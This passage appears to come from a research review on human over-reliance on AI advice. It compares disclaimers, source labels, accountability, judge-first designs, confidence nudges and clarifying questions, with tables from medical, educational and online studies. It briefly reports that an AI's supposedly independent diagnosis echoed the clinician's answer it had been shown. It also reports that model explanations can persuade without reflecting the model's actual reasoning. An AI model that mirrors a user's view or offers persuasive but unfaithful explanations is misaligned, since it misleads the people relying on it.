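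Both diagnoses fitted each case, so fewer changes wouldn't have meant better diagnoses. But the notice may have prompted some students to give reasons for disagreeing with the advice. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, it would be useful even when the decision stays the same.

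The wording closest to orientation framing appears in a small exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026). Todkar showed 52 people short paragraphs of guidance, some with a disclaimer such as "This is general information, not medical advice" in small type, in bold or as a banner at the top. Participants rated their trust in the paragraphs at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and the placement of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them.

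That second rating is close to meaningless, because people rated the disclaimer's influence 3.12 out of 5 even when the page had no disclaimer. The highest average, for bold type, was only 3.40. Todkar also argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence by making an AI seem honest, but bases this on written comments, including one from a respondent who found it reassuring that the AI seemed aware of its limits. Disclaimers could plausibly backfire this way, but the study measured opinions rather than decisions, so it can't establish that they do.

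Some evidence suggests that stronger warnings can do harm. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes with AI advice and gradually made the advice worse. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre that ran the study.

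### How over-reliance can fall while decisions get no better

Scepticism can lower accuracy because people may apply it to good advice as well as bad. The manager in the earlier example, who ruled on 100 claims, scored 79% after giving up 4 of 10 right answers to wrong advice and accepting 13 of 20 useful corrections. If a warning made her 20 percentage points less likely to accept advice that contradicted her, she would give up only 2 of the 10 right answers, halving her over-reliance. But she would also accept only 9 of the 20 useful corrections, and her accuracy would fall to 77%.

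The warning has made her harder to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between how often she accepts each is still 25 percentage points. If a warning reduces her acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, it raises her accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements where either she or the AI is right, and an insurer should switch off a system that is wrong that often.

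A classroom experiment found a similar pattern, and also a less favourable one. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT, and four of the answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only the text's general introduction.

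| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

The fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance, but the larger fall in acceptance of right answers was statistically significant. The groups were tiny, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But Puppart and Aru excluded five students who rushed through the full text, which should, if anything, have made the text look more effective than it was.

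Rejecting ChatGPT's wrong answers didn't help the students much either. Of the 69 times they did so, they then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), while guessing among the four remaining options would have succeeded 25% of the time. So even if a warning persuades people to reject a wrong answer, they still need a way to find a better one.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other changes to the advice. They recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. The first group received a recommendation with an explanation. The second received the same text plus a disclaimer that began "Remember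 to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The third received a version with red and pink highlighting on the words generated with the lowest confidence. The fourth received advice that implied the answer without stating it, either by arguing for an option without naming it in the logic questions or by leaving out the final calculation for the jars.

These are the results for the logic questions:

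| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often. With highlighting and implied answers, people also followed right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. It raised that ratio from 1.17 to 1.62. This is the best result for a general disclaimer in any of these experiments, and an exception to the researchers' conclusion that such interventions generally fail to improve appropriate reliance.

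The result may not hold up, however, because it rests on two questions. The researchers also made twelve comparisons with the plain version's ratio, across both tasks and three definitions of reliance for the jars, and only this one reached significance (*p* = 0.04). One significant result in twelve is not unusual when there is no real effect. The disclaimer brought no significant improvement on the jars, and people's final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the versions on either task.

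If the effect is real, it may depend on how easily people can check the advice. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument, so someone who takes the disclaimer seriously can reread the question and find the flaw. Someone estimating the number of jellybeans in a photograph can't check the advice this way, because the ones at the back can't be counted. A claims file falls in between, because it may contain the answer, but finding it takes time.

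Repetition is another problem. Participants saw the disclaimer four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as control-room staff stop noticing repeated false alarms. A manager who opens 20 claims a day would see the disclaimer about 5,000 times a year.

### When the output implies the answer

If an organisation banned its software from making recommendations, the software would probably have less influence, but people could still follow the answer its argument implied. On the logic questions, removing the stated answer from the advice reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 56% to 37%, so people still often inferred the answer and chose it. An insurance manager would find the implied answer even easier to infer, because she has only two rulings to choose from, while the logic questions had five options.

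When the advice in the jar task stopped before the final sum, people over-relied on it much less, moving their estimate towards bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%. But they also moved towards good advice less often, 67% of the time instead of 91%, probably because many didn't think the sum was worth doing. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had needed for their first estimate.

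Bo and colleagues found no clear sign that completing the reasoning themselves made people more certain of the result, as it might if the conclusion seemed to be their own. On the logic questions, across all the versions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one. Among people who followed the advice, only those who saw the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice.

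### Labels that name the source

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, found that for one kind of error, teachers examined a mark less critically when told it came from an AI system than when told it came from a colleague. Someone who labels a document "written by AI" may expect the reverse. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. Teachers also had a list of which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark before giving their own.

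When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the original came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the gap between the two groups at 0.30 points, the 22% increase they report (the unadjusted increase is about 14%). When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

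The AI label led these experts to correct an unfairly low mark by a fifth to a third of a point less on a ten-point scale. The reason is unexplained. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. But the teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their own marks, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even in the harsh version. Teachers may instead expect a machine to be strict and consistent, and so see less reason to soften its mark. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, although the researchers caution that the differences between groups are uncertain.

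The label was also the smaller part of the problem. Even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, nearly half of the three-point error remained, although the correct answers were listed on the screen. Some of that may be ordinary disagreement about marking, which can't be ruled out because no group graded the exercise without first seeing a mark. But the result suggests that an organisation would gain more by hiding the first mark than by relabelling it.

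Labels also seem to do little to weaken an argument. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. They were just as persuasive when the label named an AI as when it named a human expert, even though most participants believed the label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), the paper reporting the experiment, presents this result as a challenge for laws that would require such labels.

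Ignoring the label could have been sensible, because a reader can judge an argument for paying athletes on its merits without knowing who wrote it. The source matters more when a reader has to take facts on trust, as the manager does when she reads a summary of a report she hasn't opened.

A label can make people's judgments less accurate. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports on an experiment with more than 400 people who read scientific information online. Disclosing that an AI was involved lowered the credibility of correct information and raised the credibility of misinformation. If the label had made people equally wary of everything, they would at least have believed the misinformation less.

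Advice that people believe comes from an AI can also lower their confidence without changing what they choose. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people playing a money-sharing game. Participants predicted how much another player had given them, then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had set above or below each person's prediction. Participants were less confident afterwards, and confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice.

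Everyone saw the AI label, so the experiment can't show whether a human adviser would have had the same effect. It also had no group without advice, and some people may have become less sure simply because they answered twice. Still, a manager who overrules the summary could plausibly become less certain of a correct ruling.

Salvador also reports that some participants' confidence matched their accuracy. In this group, 48% of the less confident people moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident ones. These participants could make good use of the freedom to decide. Saying "the final decision is yours" tells everyone they may overrule the software, but it doesn't help them work out when they should.

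### Feeling responsible and having to answer for a decision

A statement of responsibility might still work if it made people feel responsible and that feeling made them careful. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what the feeling depends on. They asked 274 people to watch over a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The AI always left the right action available except in the last round, when every action led to a crash.

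Participants who had only one action left felt much less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Participants could also reject all the actions on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, which suggests that they didn't regard this as a real alternative.

People apparently felt responsible as long as they had some choice, however much the software had already narrowed the options. The insurance manager might therefore feel fully responsible for choosing between two readings of a claim that both lead to refusal, even though the summary left out a third that would have led to payment. The drone's overseers could at least see the greyed-out actions. The manager's feeling that a decision is her own is thus a poor guide to how much control she had over it, and a sentence that strengthened the feeling wouldn't necessarily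 give her more control.

The experiment measured how people felt after a simulated crash with no real consequences. Research on accountability comes closer to measuring behaviour. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions. The participants they made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong directions.

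Whether people rely on a summary therefore depends partly on what they have to answer for. If a manager's employer checks only how many claims she closes, she has a good reason to trust the summary and move on. An employer who checked whether her rulings were right would give her a reason to open the file.

In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Professionals who are already responsible for passengers' lives may gain little from being reminded of it, and the same could be true of doctors and claims managers.

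Both experiments predate language models by two decades. Cockpit instruments also let a person check an automated message in seconds, while checking a summary can mean going back to the whole file. Accountability can motivate the manager to do that, but it doesn't give her more time. Payment for accuracy is another motive, and it made participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz only somewhat more careful.

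The insurer would also have to design the accountability carefully. It could draw a random sample of rulings, have someone decide the same claims from the full file, and ask managers to explain any differences. Asking for an explanation only when a manager departed from the summary would be cheaper and look just as strict, but it would probably increase deference, because agreeing with the software would become the easiest decision to defend.

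### What would make a notice useful

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a notice might change: scepticism, or recognising that an answer may need checking; verification, the checking itself; and reliance, the effect of the answer on the decision. A general warning acts mainly on scepticism. It doesn't make checking quicker or show the reader which sentence to check. Since the same warning appears above good and bad summaries, it can't help her tell them apart. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. They add that the organisation posting the disclaimer is often also promoting the system as reliable.

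More specific notices have worked better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to spot lies in transcripts from a game show with help from an AI adviser. People who didn't know the adviser was poor did worse than they would have alone, but their performance recovered when they learned how accurate it was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its accuracy.

Accuracy figures help people decide how far to trust a system overall, but they are less useful for finding the occasional errors of a system that is usually right. For that, people need to know where the errors tend to occur. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which short descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. Puppart and Aru cite a similar result from Chiang and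 Yin, who reduced over-reliance with a short text explaining that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data.

Short lessons can also work selectively. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health*, tested an animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both lowered people's intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and left their intention to ask about lower-risk ones unchanged. A good warning should produce this pattern, although people may not act on their stated intentions when they have a worrying symptom. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. So the failure of Puppart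 and Aru's four-minute text doesn't mean that teaching is useless.

Wording can also change how much people rely on an AI when no answer is right or wrong. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing assistant after it was presented as possibly having values of its own. Similarly, it would have been useful for an analyst at Greenfields to know which measure the agent tended to favor. She would have learned what she was choosing between from "This agent usually prefers yield per hectare; another analyst might use yield per dollar", but not from "The final decision is yours." No one has tested whether the more specific sentence would have changed her decision, and she might have agreed with the agent anyway, for good reasons.

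For the insurer, a specific notice might read "In our last audit, 8 of 100 summaries left out an attached report; compare the list of attachments." The manager could make this check in a minute. Suppose the notice cut the number of right answers she gave up from 4 to 2 and left her just as willing to accept the AI's useful corrections. Her accuracy would then rise from 79% to 81%, one point above the AI alone, whereas the blanket warning lowered it to 77%.

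Before writing that notice, the insurer would have to audit 100 summaries against their files, which costs far more than adding a disclaimer. It would also have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model. Otherwise the manager might keep comparing lists of attachments long after the software had stopped missing attachments and started making a different mistake.

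## Which changes to the order and form of AI advice have been tested?

A notice doesn't change the manager's routine of opening the summary, reading it and signing. An insurer could change it by holding the summary back until she has looked at the file, making her wait, having the software ask her a question, or showing her the arguments for each ruling. Researchers have tested versions of each change, mostly on tasks where the advice was clearly right or wrong.

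### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt a first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this approach, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. A long explanation may only improve that impression. They tested three ways of making people think about the question itself. In the first, the AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button. In the second, participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed the message "AI is processing the image".

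The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants had no AI, and others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
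|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people who had gone through the forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. That difference could be chance, but if real, it would explain why overall accuracy didn't rise even though people caught more of the AI's errors. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could also be chance.

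None of the three designs clearly beat the others. Participants found them more complex than getting the AI's suggestion immediately. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. On the stricter measure, the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their share of right answers rose from 2% to 11%, while the share for people who enjoy it less rose from 3% to 6%. Both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient.

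A medical trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no such benefit (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. This group included final-year medical students (37.5%), whom the paper counts as physicians. All participants first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then made it progressively less accurate. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

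Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before listening to the recording as often as they liked and classifying it. The others listened first, gave a classification and a confidence rating, then saw the verdict and could listen again before giving a final classification. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, but in the last block those who had judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. Since there were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong by then, those who had judged first gave its wrong answer 48% of the time, and the others 35%.

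Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because the classifications that participants gave before seeing the AI's verdict were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the final ones. But participants' confidence in their own first classifications fell, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

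The last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, the pictures didn't match the sounds, and few real systems are wrong every time. The lack of an overall benefit is more convincing, although a trial this small could have missed a modest one. The difference between the comparison groups may also matter. In the meal experiment, people who saw the suggestion immediately could copy it without studying the photograph, so having to judge first gave people a reason to look. In the heart-sound trial, everyone listened to the recording anyway, so judging first had less to add.

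Consulting the AI first may even be better when it is usually right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders among 70 US clinicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group recorded their own analysis using conventional resources, then submitted it to the AI. For both groups, the AI then produced a table of agreements and disagreements with a short critique of each diagnosis, and clinicians could question the AI.

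Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they consulted the AI after recording a judgment, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect a patient, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Among clinicians who recorded a judgment first, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

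Cases took an average of 688 seconds when people recorded their own judgment first and 631 seconds when they saw the AI's advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the judgment-first average was 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the AI-first average.

The record-first design also had an unexpected flaw, because the AI received the clinician's answer before producing its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. A clinician could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the clinician's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

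A recorded first judgment has uses even if it doesn't improve the decision. It lets an employer calculate RAIR and RSR once the right answer is known, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. But it would take the insurance manager far more than a minute or two, because she has to read the file before she can judge the claim. She could read only the two surveyors' reports and record the most likely cause, but nobody has tested how well a partial first judgment works.

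### A signal that changes from case to case

A signal that differs from one recommendation to the next could help readers decide which recommendations to doubt, which a general warning can't do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a signal. They randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, to one of two versions of a task. Each physician worked through six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

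Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendation. In the other group, opening the panel revealed a two-part nudge. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging over three language models from different families. According to the registration by the trial's sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at least that high but below 100%, and green that it was 100%. Standard cautions stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

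Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points in the 2025 trial in Pakistan, which used an older model.

The trial's abstract combines all six cases in one score, so the 7.6-point gain doesn't show how physicians treated good and bad advice separately. If the nudge made no difference to the three sound recommendations, it must have raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If it instead put physicians off good advice and lowered scores on the sound recommendations by 5 points, it must have raised scores on the flawed ones by about 20. Either result would be a success in a trial where half the advice was wrong, but the second might do harm in a hospital where nearly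 all of it is right.

The traffic light changed the content of the advice as well as its appearance, because it added assessments from three other models. There was no particular reason for those models to repeat an error that a researcher had inserted. They may be worse at catching an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, since models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. The light could then be green above a wrong answer, which might be worse than no light. The nudge takes the physician almost no time, but it requires running three extra models for every recommendation.

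Since the same physicians received both parts, the trial can't show which one helped. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) gives some reason to think the second did. Its study of 272 people compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. An overall accuracy figure did help the people who tried to spot lies in game-show transcripts, but their adviser was poor.

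People in Wang's study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. An insurer that asks managers whether a signal is informative could therefore discard one that improves their decisions.

### Slowing people down only when they trust too much

A compulsory wait wastes time when the person would have judged the advice well anyway. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to intervene only when people were likely to misjudge how much to rely on the AI. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

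When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust in it predicted whether they switched to its answer. If the AI was wrong, they switched 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. If the AI was right, they rejected its answer 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tried a pause with the members of the public. People whose last trust rating was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final decision. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, as a pause can give a trusting person time to notice a flaw. People whose trust was below 5 instead saw a ten-second message that the AI was thinking before its answer appeared. This didn't help, as a pause gives a distrustful person no reason to accept the answer.

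The explanations gave participants with low trust an argument for the AI's answer, and those with high trust one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Both the doctors and the members of the public made better decisions. In a further test on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%. Few designs have reduced both. However, each group had only 30 people, and the figures cover only moments of high or low trust. The explanations could also change how trust developed, so those moments may not have been fully comparable between the groups.

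Always showing the same explanations worked less well. When the AI was overconfident and people's trust in it was high, those who always saw reasons against its answer did worse than those who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason think people read such reasons less closely when they always appear.

The design needs information that most offices lack. Participants learned the right answer after every problem and reported their trust each time. The researchers also tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction, but their methods were poor at identifying when it was high or low. The insurance manager seldom learns the right answer, and she would probably tire of rating the software after every claim. An insurer that wanted more refusals could also abuse the design by telling its software to offer supporting arguments only when the software favoured refusing. Srinivasan and Thomason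 recommend telling users that the software is tracking their trust.

### When the AI asks the questions

Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, to find out what the user wants. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, found signs that these questions make users think less. In the experiment, 180 people each faced three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half received the assistant's response directly, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Of the three responses each person saw, one met all the requirements in the brief and two broke one requirement each. The brief stayed on the screen, so people could find the broken requirement by comparing the response with it.

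In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves, then follow that preference but propose a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
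| Accepted a flawed response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Gap in acceptance | 22 points | 24 points |

The questions made people more accepting of good and bad responses alike and hardly changed how well they told the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because people who had answered questions got responses that matched their preferences, while the others got responses based on a randomly chosen preference. But answering questions gave people no more reason to accept flaws unrelated to their answers. For example, a buyer who has said she owns a drill has no more reason to accept a two-week delivery.

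People were most likely to accept a flawed response when the flaw was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those responses, compared with 43% when the assistant hadn't asked about the flawed part. They apparently took the question as a sign that the assistant had dealt with the subject. A claims manager could react the same way if the software asked whether she wanted the surveyors' findings in order of date or importance, and then left out one surveyor's findings.

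Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which questions designed to make people reason about a model's claims helped them recognise flawed ones. In the insurer's case, the software could ask "Which surveyor inspected the pipe?" and wait for a reply before showing its account of the cause. The manager would have to open the reports to answer. This would take time on every insurance claim, and it would help only if the question happened to concern the part of the summary that was wrong.

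### Other kinds of explanation, and the case for each option

In most experiments, the explanation supports the AI's answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would judge an answer better if the explanation described the AI's uncertainty. The study asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, a language model supplied a verdict, a percentage for its certainty, and two source documents that people could open. One group also read why the model had reached its verdict. A second group read what made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. For a third group, the explanation only restated the verdict and percentage in a sentence. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

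People used correct verdicts far more often than wrong ones, but the type of explanation made no clear difference to how often they used either. They still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restated verdict.

The documents seem to have mattered more. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, by contrast, most people never clicked on a source. Warren and colleagues made checking easy by placing the documents in the same window and allowing up to five minutes for each claim. In early sessions with no time limit, people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers added the limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the verdict. An insurer might therefore gain more from placing each surveyor's own words beside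 the summary than from requesting a longer explanation from the model.

Sun (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this experiment, points out that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Reading such an explanation carefully would tell the manager little about whether to believe the answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes two studies in which participants often spent very little time on explanations, especially when the AI agreed with what they already thought. People who were new to AI readily gave up a correct first answer for a misleading suggestion.

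The form of an explanation matters in some settings. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy most. A differential diagnosis, which lists several conditions that could explain the findings, made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning may help because radiologists can compare each step with the scan. A list of alternatives may make the model's preferred diagnosis look as if it has already been compared with the others and found more likely.

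This suggests that showing both sides may not be enough. Advocates of "evaluative AI" want software to set out the evidence for and against each option without recommending any. Razeghi's proposal to compare several readings before choosing is similar. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a system for assessing a skin lesion, which rules out unlikely conditions, keeps a few such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and shows the evidence for and against each. The paper is a case study of one clinical project, so it can explain how such a system would work but cannot establish that doctors decide better with it.

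Srinivasan and Thomason came closest to a controlled test of two-sided advice. Their counter-arguments helped people who trusted the AI too much, but the advice still began with the AI's answer. There is even less evidence for decisions with more than one defensible option. Every agent at Greenfields argued for a single option, so the trial can't show whether analysts would have decided more independently after hearing the best case for both. None of the experiments in this section measured a flip rate.

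The insurer could find out by adding a page with both causes to its test of closed claims. Even a balanced page has to put one cause first, so half the managers should see seepage first and the other half should see the burst pipe first. If the order made no difference to their rulings, the page would have removed at least that source of influence. The page would also be longer than a one-sided summary, and a manager in a hurry might read only the first half.

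### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how easily people could find the errors. When Zheng and colleagues tried out their materials on 21 people, six noticed a response that broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed a response that contradicted its source. More time or a second look helps little when people have nothing to check the answer against. Being able to find the error isn't always enough, since the physicians in the heart-sound trial classified the recordings fairly well by themselves and then abandoned many of their right answers.

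Whether people see AI advice before or after making their own judgment matters less than one might expect. The dermatologists who used CORA all answered before seeing its advice, and they still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. Answering first gives people a position to defend, but they may not defend it if they think the AI knows better. Answering first probably helps most when people would otherwise not have looked at the evidence at all.

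Error rates make a larger difference. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and, on the rough estimate above, lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong half the time, forcing would have raised overall accuracy by about 7 points. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, it would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. A design that improves decisions in an experiment with many planted errors can therefore make them worse when the model is more accurate. It might still be worthwhile if the rare errors were much more harmful than the missed good advice.

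The studies also measured different outcomes. If a study counts only how often people follow wrong advice, a change that makes them distrust all advice will look like an improvement. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial shows the benefit of good advice but provides little evidence about protection from bad advice. The heart-sound trial reported overall accuracy in each block, which combines the two effects. Zheng and colleagues measured acceptance of both correct and flawed responses, which was necessary to show that clarifying questions barely changed people's ability to tell them apart.

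The table compares each design with the same kind of advice without it, except that Everett and colleagues' row compares the two orders.

| Design | Population | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, after a first answer or after a wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 online participants | Fell from 64% to 48% on one measure; no clear change on the stricter one | No direct measure; accuracy when the AI was right may have fallen by about 5 points | A click, an extra answer or 30 seconds; more complex to use |
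| First answer, then advice (Schlicker and colleagues) | 48 physicians, including final-year students | No overall benefit in accuracy; 48% against 35% in the last block | No separate measure | A second classification of every sound |
| Recorded judgment, then AI (Everett and colleagues) | 70 US clinicians | No separate measure | No separate measure; 8.9 points lower on diagnosis and next steps than with AI first | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case |
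| Accuracy figure and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | 72 AI-trained physicians | Overall score rose by 7.6 points, good and bad advice combined | Included in the same score | Three extra models per recommendation |
| Pause when trust is high (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Members of the public, 30 per group | Fell | Fell when combined with over-reliance; no separate figure | 10 seconds, plus a trust rating after every problem |
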